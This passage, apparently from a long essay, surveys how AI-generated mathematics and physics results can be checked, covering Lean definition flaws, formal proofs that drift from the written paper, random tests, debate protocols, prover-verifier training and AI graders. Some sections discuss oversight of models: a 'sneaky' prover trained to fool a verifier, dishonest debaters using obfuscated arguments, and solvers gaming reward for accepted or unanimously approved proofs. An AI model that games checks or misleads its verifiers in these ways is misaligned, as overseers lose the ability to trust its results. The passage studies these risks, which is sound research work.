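Buzzard also discusses a formal proof, announced by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists every one, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic. A reader would have to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library to be sure what the Lean statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

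In his view, the strongest evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Mathematicians already accepted the classification. If one definition had described the wrong group, the list would probably have been incomplete, the statement would have been false and the proof would have failed.

This argument doesn't apply to problems a system sets itself. Nobody knows beforehand whether the intended statement is true, so a successful proof is only weak evidence that the definitions are right. It might even be evidence that they are wrong, because a system that tries thousands of statements will succeed most often with the easy ones, and a mistake in a definition can make a hard statement easy to prove.

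The stamp loop can show how this might happen. Suppose a system wants a name for the largest amount that stamps of a and b cents can't make, and defines `stuck a b` as

`sSup {n | ¬ ∃ x y : ℕ, a * x + b * y = n}`

The part in braces is the set of amounts that the stamps can't make, and `sSup` picks out its largest member. For 3 and 5 cents this correctly gives 7. But for 4 and 6 cents, the set has no largest member. Lean must return something, and for counting numbers it returns 0.

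The system then tries many pairs of values, notices a pattern and proves that `stuck` is 0 whenever two stamp values share a factor greater than 1. A reader would naturally take this to mean that such stamps have no awkward amounts, but they have infinitely many. The proof is valid, and the theorem is new to the system.

### How to test a definition

People could test a new definition in several ways before trusting theorems about it. The table applies six tests to `stuck`, a definition with a known flaw.

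| Test | What the definition gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar case: 3 and 5 cents should give 7 | 7 | Pass |
| A case with no answer: 4 and 6 cents | 0 | Fail |
| An expected property: swapping the two values changes nothing | True for all values | Pass |
| An expected property: stamps can make every larger amount | False for 4 and 6 cents, which can't make 7 | Fail |
| A known theorem: for values above 1 with no common factor, the answer is the product minus the sum | True | Pass |
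| An independent restatement: the smallest N above which stamps can make everything | The same number for all values | Pass |

Four of the six tests miss the flaw. The most surprising miss is the restatement, which starts from a different idea but gives the same wrong answer. With 4-cent and 6-cent stamps, no N meets its condition, and Lean's function for the smallest member of a set also returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean would then accept a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. Tests are most useful where a definition might give a wrong value, such as when a set is empty or infinite or a formula divides by zero.

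A better definition would avoid the default value. The system could define N as the stuck amount if the stamps can't make N but can make every amount above it. For 4 and 6 cents, no N meets both conditions, so the false impression can't arise. For any pair of values, at most one N meets them, so a reader who understands the conditions doesn't need to read how the system calculates N. With larger definitions, if a system proves that only one object has a short list of properties, people could check the list and skip the thousand lines that construct the object.

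**Short statements** make checking easier. In the Riemann release, the statements came to 19 lines, apart from the definitions in Mathlib. A participant in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion recommended putting statements in separate files that import only Mathlib, because these provide a clear target. Lean's public formalisation leaderboard has a similar rule. Its problems should mostly use definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of additional setup, and reviewers check each new one. A research loop could follow the same rule, but then it couldn't pose questions about genuinely new concepts.

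**Links to known theorems** can reduce the number of definitions that people have to trust. Maier reports that volunteers combined the Riemann proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, an upper limit on the sum of a number's divisors that mathematicians knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Stating it requires logarithms and divisors but no zeta function. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been accidentally trivial, Robin's inequality would have been easy to prove too, which nobody would believe. People could come to trust a self-posed problem in the same way if it implied something they already understood, but a problem with no such links would lack this evidence.

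**Independent restatement** works only if the people or systems involved make different mistakes. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes Meta's announcement in the spring of 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking of whether the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious errors, and one reported that he couldn't find a single accurate statement in a book where Meta had claimed 56% were accurate. Models have improved since then, but an AI judge that makes the same mistakes as the translator has the same weakness as a majority vote in self-play.

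The amount to check could also grow with each turn of the loop. If a system defines a concept in terms of its earlier concepts, people have to understand those too, and after a hundred turns even a one-line question could depend on thousands of lines. Mathlib avoids much repeated checking because its community vets a definition once and everyone can then use it. In a research loop, a new definition would probably also have to pass people's tests before later questions could build on it. That would keep the reading manageable, but the loop would have to wait for people.

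### When the written proof is a different proof

AI companies often publish a formal proof alongside a paper. The kernel has checked only the argument in Lean, though readers may assume that it has also checked the argument in the paper.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time. It also released a formal proof in Lean (Cook 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). In October Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean proof with OpenAI's paper and found that they did not correspond.

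The paper and the Lean proof differ in a lemma that limits how sharply a function can vary. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper's lemma requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the original function. The nearest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. The two also differ in a bound on the effect of pressure in the fluid. The Lean version of the bound contains an extra quantity, and its proof is substantially different.

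A smaller experiment shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for a Lean version of the proof, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this version, so the theorem was proved even though the proof they had supplied was wrong.

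The usual procedure encourages an AI system to depart from the written proof it is formalizing. The system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't compare the code with the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by finding another argument.

Bastounis and colleagues explicitly do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt only that anybody has checked the paper's individual lemmas, which other mathematicians might want to use. The Riemann release could not have this problem because it came with no written proof, as Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

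They also argue more generally that faithful translation is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution, then uses it in simple algebra. The algebra makes sense only if such an n exists. No program can decide this for every equation, so no program can always tell whether the passage has a faithful translation.

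This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but people can't meet that standard either. A translator could require a proof that the number exists before continuing. It would refuse some valid texts but would not have to mistranslate this one. The argument is a good reason to distrust a system that always produces an answer, but it gives little indication of how often a careful translator would make mistakes on ordinary mathematics.

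AI can help find the mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages in OpenAI's proof, and it identified each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They had told it where to look, and finding two mismatches doesn't guarantee that there are no others. But comparing a paper with its Lean code lemma by lemma would be a much smaller task than checking the paper from scratch.

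Sometimes the formal proof doesn't cover the main result. Buzzard counted 290 of OpenAI's October results with Lean code and found that in about 38 (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the paper's main theorem.

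The problem also arises in easier mathematics. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

### What the kernel cannot judge

A proof assistant's kernel can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem matters. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to lead the same work by hand, compiled Anthropic's code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

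The formalisation was still impressive, and it was a useful test of whether AI could formalise a very long argument. But mathematicians had accepted a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so the kernel's check settled no open question. The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. The kernel accepted the other 800 by the same standard, and it would accept `stuck 4 6 = 0` as well. A system rewarded for each accepted theorem would therefore have earned a large reward, part of it for theorems the final proof didn't use.

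## How can results without a formal proof be checked?

Some results without a formal proof are still easy to check, because they come with a certificate or because a few random tests would expose a mistake. For the rest, people have to rely on expert referees, AI graders or arguments between AI systems, which catch many mistakes but are less reliable than a proof assistant's kernel.

### The October release

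Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results out of the 719 manuscripts in its October 2026 release, or about 42%. Leech and colleagues pointed out on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Torres notes that by 12 November many of the results had still not gone through the tests that Buzzard recommends for Lean code. According to Fortnow, OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

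Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for work at the frontier. The collection had grown from 372 results to 377 by 20 November, according to Quanta Magazine.

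Errors can spread between the manuscripts because they build on one another. One of them claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be only 86%. The risk of error would grow with each step of a research loop that built every result on the last.

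A week before the release, a group of mathematicians had published advice on how to handle such results. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, it formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, but it is independent and its members take no payment. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey. For results that nobody yet understands, it asks AI companies to:

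- search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently;
- rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls and that records every change;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalised;
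- explain how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve;
- help to pay for the work of understanding the results.

The group would prefer companies not to test advanced problems on private models at all. OpenAI followed part of the advice by publishing the number of problems it attempted and the average amount of computing used, and by promising to fund workshops. But it put the papers in its own repository, and it provided prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

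### Certificates in practice

The easiest results to check come with a certificate, which is evidence that a reader can check without knowing how the system found the answer. Suppose the system in the stamp loop asks for the largest amount that 6-, 9- and 20-cent stamps can't make, and answers 43. It can list a way to make each amount from 44 to 49, such as 44 = 20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6. Adding 6-cent stamps to these gives every larger amount. To confirm that 43 can't be made, a reader only has to try zero, one and two 20-cent stamps, which leave 43, 23 and 3 cents. 6-cent and 9-cent stamps can't make any of these amounts.

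Research problems are harder to check automatically. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the difficulties that Epoch AI's *Open Problems* and a similar benchmark, HorizonMath, have had with such checks.

A check can accept a wrong answer. HorizonMath accepts a formula for an unknown number if the two agree to high precision, but numbers can agree closely without being equal. For example, e^(π√163) is less than a trillionth away from 262,537,412,640,768,744, so a checker that allowed an error of that size would wrongly accept it as a whole number. HorizonMath therefore treats accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. It also has a language model reject answers that simply contain the digits of the target.

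A check can also reject a right answer, which is why Epoch AI removed two of its problems in July 2026.

A checker of this kind can never show that the object doesn't exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable as stated. This limitation would be a serious difficulty for self-posed problems, because when a system invents a new kind of object, it is usually unknown whether any exist.

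Most mathematical results also don't come with a certificate that is easy to check. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release (21%), and even a counterexample can be hard to check.

### Freivalds' test

Random tests can make some large calculations cheap to check. Suppose a system claims to have multiplied two large square grids of numbers, or matrices, so that A × B = C. With n rows and columns, the school method takes about n³ steps to repeat. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds described a much faster test:

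1. Toss a coin for each entry of a column of n numbers, r, to make it 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two answers differ.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system wrongly gives 51 for the last number.

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
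|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

If C is not the product AB, at least half of the possible columns r of 0s and 1s expose the mistake. The difference AB − C has some nonzero entry d. The columns can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the entry that d is multiplied by. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the corresponding entry of (AB − C)r by d, so the result can't be zero for both columns. At least one column in each pair therefore exposes the mistake.

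If the claimed matrix product C is wrong, it has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round of the check, and at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 independent rounds. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, while multiplying them by the school method takes a trillion.

The system must not know the random columns in advance. If it did, it could choose a wrong C that passed all 20 rounds.

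### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a prover with a great deal. The prover may lie, but random questions make it very likely that the checker will notice.

Suppose f(x, y) = 3x + 5y + xy. The prover claims that f adds up to 17 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The checker could do this sum itself, but the method also works when there are too many cases to add.

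1. The prover adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 7x + 5. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 5 + 12 = 17, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random value, say x = 10. The formula gives 75, so the prover must now defend the claim that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 75.
3. The prover sends f(10, y) = 15y + 30. Its values at 0 and 1 are 30 and 45, which add up to 75.
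4. The checker picks another random value, say y = 4, and the formula gives 90. It calculates f(10, 4) = 30 + 20 + 40 = 90 for itself and accepts.

A prover that claimed 18 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the checker picks x at random from a million values, the wrong formula has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right number at that x. If it gives a wrong number, the prover has to defend a new false claim, and in the last step the checker does the calculation itself. With 50 variables, the sum would have about 10^15 terms, but the checker would need only 50 rounds.

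In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle any question that a computer could answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation took. This class of questions, called PSPACE, includes the question of who wins many board games when both sides play perfectly. But the prover may need an enormous amount of computing, and somebody has to state the question exactly, so the method can't be applied directly to a proof in ordinary language.

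### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a version for ordinary language in *AI safety via debate*. Two strong models argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which one was more truthful. Suppose one model presents a 1,000-page proof and the other says the proof is wrong. The first model defends its claim about what each part establishes, while the critic says which 100 pages contain the mistake, then which ten, then which one, so the judge has to read only that page.

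In theory, a judge who can check only short arguments could use debate to decide any question in PSPACE, provided both debaters argue perfectly. But a real debater may not know where the mistake in an argument is.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a critic knows that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it. Suppose a dishonest model claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor, so the critic knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which. The dishonest model may not know either. In this example the critic could show the judge the quick test, but often there is no such shortcut. The critic can then say only that there is a mistake somewhere,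 and a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, valid proof.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it can't reliably pick out the wrong probabilities. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

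The main assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities would not change its conclusion. The argument about 1,000 ranges is not stable, because the number is prime only if all 1,000 claims are true, and the estimator could give each claim a probability of 99.9% and be nearly right about each. A system with a correct but unstable argument would have to find a stable one, which may not exist for some true results. The protocol's guarantee is a theorem about ideal debaters, so it doesn't show how well current models would do.

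Experiments with real debaters have mostly used questions about a text that the judge can't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. The earliest experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels.

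| Experiment | Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | A program that saw six pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74%, with one adviser who was right half the time | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | A weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |

These are large gains, but the judges lacked information rather than ability. A debater could quote the decisive sentence from the story and the judge would understand it at once, whereas a judge can see every line of a difficult proof and still not follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations with weaker models as judges. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed in tasks such as mathematics,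 where debaters and judge saw the same question. Debate is therefore a promising way to find the relevant line in a long proof, but there is little evidence that it works when the judge doesn't understand that line.

### Training models to write checkable proofs

Another approach rewards a solver for proofs that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with primary-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model to write solutions in two roles. They rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that convinced the small model in the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convinced it in the sneaky role. They then trained the small model on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

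People working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, even though the small model, not people, had taken part in the training. When the training rewarded only correct answers, people made nearly twice as many mistakes as before. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, which is a good reason to keep the version of the model that writes them away from users.

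The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only to be correct. A research loop might avoid some of this loss by having one model find a proof and another rewrite it. But both roles in the training depend on knowing which answers are correct. When a system sets its own problems, nobody knows the answers in advance, so the skill would have to carry over from easier problems with known answers.

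### Expert referees

The First Proof project provides the best evidence on how hard it is for people to grade AI-written proofs. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own unpublished research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a week. They chose questions with proofs of about five pages or less. A statement can have several correct proofs, so grading required an expert.

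Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's answers and six of Google DeepMind's Aletheia's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of the six. The conditions were loose, since OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt said the models had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems between them, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

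The models' mistakes also differed from a student's. They cited a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or buried a crucial error in a tedious calculation. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that AI solutions in the second round, in June, often handled routine steps meticulously but skipped over the hardest ones, sometimes calling them standard. This makes the proofs look better than they are, because careful routine work usually suggests that a human author has been careful elsewhere too.

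For that round, 30 experts graded 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, with two or three referees per solution. The organisers classed an error as minor rather than major if the referee was so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right.

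Even expert referees often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for AI graders that uses these solutions. The test left out the nine or ten solutions from one system whose proofs were full of errors, and kept only those of the other solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16, so the referees had agreed on little more than half of the other solutions.

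Refereeing on this scale also takes many people. The October release left 419 manuscripts without a complete formal proof. At the same ratio of referees to solutions, refereeing them would take about 320 experts, and many of them are far longer than 12 pages.

A third round, with results released on 14 October, took the readers' time into account in its scoring. Jiang and colleagues explain that a wrong proof could receive a negative mark, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result received zero. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one gains, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty were nine times the reward, that threshold would be 90%.

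*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems, so three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. The three rounds used different problems and rules, so the rising scores don't measure progress precisely. A similar penalty would discourage a research loop from submitting doubtful proofs and leaving people to find the errors.

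None of these rounds tested whether AI could pose a good question. The organisers said in June that they had no concrete proposals for an experiment to test this.

### AI graders

AI graders are fast enough to keep up with AI solvers, but their marks can be too high. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI and human grades for university-level proofs and found that some models gave marks up to 0.36 higher on average than people did. Human graders gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's graph theory proofs an average of 0.50, and those of the best solver, Gemini 3.0 Pro, an average of 0.91 overall. An error of 0.36 would close most of that gap. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well grade better.

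A grader's overall accuracy can also be misleading. Of the 16 proofs in the test built from First Proof, 13 had errors, so a program that rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time. The test therefore lists 24 errors that the human referees found, which can be used to check whether a grader rejects a proof for the right reason. But the test has only three correct proofs, too few to show much about how often a grader rejects good ones.

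Models already seem useful for finding faults. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that Vakil added a note about eight hours later, because several people had told him about problems they found in the proof using different AI models. Someone would have to read about two pages a minute to finish the draft in that time.

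A fault reported by a model is much easier to trust than an approval, because an expert can check the objection against the line in question, however the model found it. If the model reports no faults, the expert would have to read all 940 pages to confirm that there are none.

### When several models agree

Accepting a proof only if several models all approve it is a much weaker check when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three graders misses 20% of wrong proofs. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only 0.8%. Now suppose every model misses the same 10% of wrong proofs, perhaps because they all learned the same misconception from similar text, and their other mistakes are independent. Each grader still misses 20% in total, but about 10% of wrong proofs now get past all three, and adding 100 more graders would hardly reduce that.

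Whether graders make independent errors or share a misconception matters most when correct proofs are rare. If 200 of 1,000 proofs are correct and the graders accept all of those, they would also accept about six wrong ones if their errors were independent, or 3% of everything accepted. With the shared misconception, they would accept about 81 wrong ones, or 29%. Training could make this worse, because a solver rewarded for unanimous approval would learn to write wrong proofs that every grader accepts.

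The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes a sensible way of using several models in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He gives a promising argument to two or three of them, asks what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation.

Sometimes reviewers only appear to agree. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which Gemini, GPT and Claude reviewed a proof that wrongly claimed to settle a problem. All three appeared to reject it, but the call to Claude had failed, and the software recorded the failure as a rejection. Rejecting by default is safer than accepting, and rejection was the right result here, but the record showed three judgments when there had been only two. A research system that learned from such records would treat failed calls as mathematical objections.

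Idrissi also asks how people would know that a reliable system was still reliable if they stopped checking it, and recommends continuing independent audits. The audits can cover just a sample of results. If experts checked 100 randomly chosen accepted results and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the accepted results were wrong. They would need a new sample whenever the model changed or the loop switched to a different kind of problem, and a loop that sets its own problems might switch often.

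## How could answers to self-posed physics questions be checked?

People can check a physics answer by calculating it in a different way and by comparing it with measurements. Calculation may be enough if the question is what an accepted theory implies. A new law or theory also has to be tested against nature by experiment or observation. Because experiments are slow, an AI research system could make claims about nature much faster than anyone could test them.

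### Three kinds of question

A derivation can be valid and still not describe nature. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used Newton's laws to calculate how fast Mercury's orbit should rotate. The real orbit rotates faster by about 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, per century. The fault was in Newton's theory of gravity rather than the algebra, and Einstein's general relativity explained the difference in 1915. A proof assistant would still have accepted a correct derivation from Newton's laws.

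The right check therefore depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence of an accepted theory | According to Newton's laws, how much longer does a wide swing of a pendulum take than a narrow one? | It follows from the theory |
| A new law fitted to data | What formula describes the swings we have timed? | It also predicts swings that nobody used to find it |
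| A new theory | Is gravity something other than what Einstein described? | Its predictions hold up, including where they differ from the old theory's |

Consequences of accepted theories are the closest to mathematics, but a proof assistant often can't check them because nobody has stated the theory exactly enough. The physics blog 4gravitons gives the example of the theory Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954. Any physicist would be happy with it, but physicists take shortcuts that mathematicians don't accept.

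A system that writes its own questions also has to make clear whether each one is about an equation or the physical object it describes. The usual equation for a pendulum assumes a rigid rod, and it has valid solutions for swings of more than 90 degrees to each side. If the weight hung from a string, the string would go slack during such a swing and the weight would fall. A theorem about these swings would therefore be true of the equation but false of a weight on a string.

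### Testing a pendulum formula

Suppose a system asks how the width of a pendulum's swing affects its period, the time for one full swing there and back. It answers that the period is 1 + a²/8 times that of a tiny swing, where a is the largest angle from the vertical in radians (1 radian is about 57 degrees). Physicists could apply a series of checks, starting with the easiest.

| Check | What happens | Result |
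|---|---|---|
| Units | The angle and the factor are both pure numbers | Pass |
| Symmetry | Starting on the left or the right (a or −a) gives the same period | Pass |
| Known limit | The factor approaches 1 as the swing gets smaller | Pass |
| Independent calculation | The correction should start with a²/16 | Fail |
| Simulation | At a = 1, numerical integration gives about 1.066 and the formula gives 1.125 | Fail |
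| Held-out data | The formula disagrees with timings of wide swings that the system never saw | Fail |
| New prediction | Ten swings of a 2-second pendulum at a = 1 should take 22.5 seconds | Ready to test |
| Experiment | They take about 21.3 seconds | Fail |

The first three checks are weak because 1 + a²/100 and 1 + 50a² would also pass them. They are still worth doing because they take almost no time and would rule out an answer such as 1 + a/8, which gives different periods for the left and the right.

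The independent calculation shows where the mistake could have come from. Gravity pulls the pendulum back with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is its angle, and for moderate angles sin θ is close to θ − θ³/6. Substituting a swing of the form θ = a cos Ωt, where Ω is the frequency, and keeping only the part that varies at that frequency gives

`Ω² = Ω₀² (1 − a²/8)`

Here Ω₀ is the frequency of a tiny swing. Taking the square root halves the correction, so the frequency falls by a fraction of about a²/16 and the period grows by about the same fraction. A system that omitted the square root would get a²/8.

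Held-out data can also give false reassurance. The corrected formula, 1 + a²/16, is within 0.4% of the true value for swings of up to 1 radian. If all the data came from that range, the formula would also fit the measurements the system had set aside. But at 3 radians it gives 1.56, while the true factor is 2.57. A new law therefore needs to be tested outside the range of the data used to find it.

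The experimenter also has to choose a swing wide enough that the possible answers differ measurably. At 1 radian, the wrong formula is off by more than a second over ten swings, which anyone with a stopwatch would notice, but at 0.1 radians it is off by only about a hundredth of a second.

### Checking a calculation by doing another

AI has already contributed to work in theoretical physics that others have partly confirmed. The work concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which depends on whether its spin points along or against its motion. Physicists often presumed that, at the simplest level of approximation, the amplitude was zero if exactly one gluon had minus helicity.

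*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual argument that these amplitudes are zero fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. The paper's formulas quickly grew complicated, reaching 32 terms for six gluons. For a special case, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a simple formula that covers any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it.

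The team checked the result by hand with an older method that is equivalent to adding up all the ways the gluons can interact. They also confirmed that it had the required symmetries and the right limit as one gluon's energy falls to zero. One of the symmetries is easy to check for four gluons, where the central part of the amplitude is

`A = ½ (s₂₃ s₄₁ + s₁₂ s₃₄)`

and each s is +1 or −1. Moving every gluon one place along, so that 1 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 1, should change nothing. It turns the first product into s₃₄ s₁₂ and the second into s₂₃ s₄₁, so the sum stays the same.

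Two months later, Serrani and Skvortsov (2026) recalculated the amplitudes for three and four gluons from a simpler related theory in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*. Their four-gluon result matched the published form. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) recovered one of the terms starting from a curved spacetime. These calculations support the surprising claim that the amplitudes are not zero, but they don't test GPT-5.2 Pro's general formula, which covers any number of gluons.

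Serrani and Skvortsov also found that the four-gluon answer changes with a technical choice about how particles travel between interactions, so two correct calculations could disagree if they used different conventions. A self-posed physics question would have to specify its conventions, just as a Lean statement has to specify whether zero counts as a natural number.

Physicists normally compare amplitudes with measurements at colliders such as the Large Hadron Collider, as *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* explains. They can't do that directly here, because the new amplitudes exist only for momenta that are complex numbers or in a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time. The result is about the equations of an accepted theory, so calculation is the right way to check it.

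Another case still needs this kind of checking. The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists often calculate with it by treating the forces as small corrections, but that fails for quantities such as the proton's mass. They can instead replace space and time with a grid, or lattice, but the natural way of putting a left-handed particle on the grid also produces an unwanted right-handed one. An existing method removes the unwanted particle, but for more than 25 years nobody had settled one of the method's ingredients for the full Standard Model.

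OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* presents a candidate solution by the physicist Nathaniel Craig. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), Craig had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every case, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. Blanco's *GPT-6 Astra y la definición candidata del modelo estándar* (2026) reports that three specialists reviewed the paper, which still awaits verification.

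Peer review alone would not be enough to check the answers. *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes an article in the journal *Physics Letters B* based on an original idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim examined the article after publication and concluded that it was wrong.

### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

Applying the usual methods of quantum theory to general relativity produces infinities, and physicists can't remove all of them. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a way around this problem. Chandrasekaran is at Stanford and, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026), also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. He developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (short pieces of text). The 83-page paper does not specify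 which steps came from the model.

Physicists usually fix a background spacetime and study small ripples in it. Chandrasekaran instead starts from light cones, the surfaces that flashes of light trace out in spacetime. A cone spreading out from one event and another closing in on a later event enclose a region called a causal diamond. He solves part of Einstein's equations on the edges of the diamond and turns the quantities that remain free into quantum ones. He then builds larger regions by joining diamonds, summing over all possible states of the boundary they share.

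The paper claims that these sums are finite. For example, it gives a finite formula for the amplitude for a pair of gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity, to appear and disappear. The same calculation becomes infinite if it is first expanded in powers of the strength of gravity. A much simpler sum behaves in a similar way:

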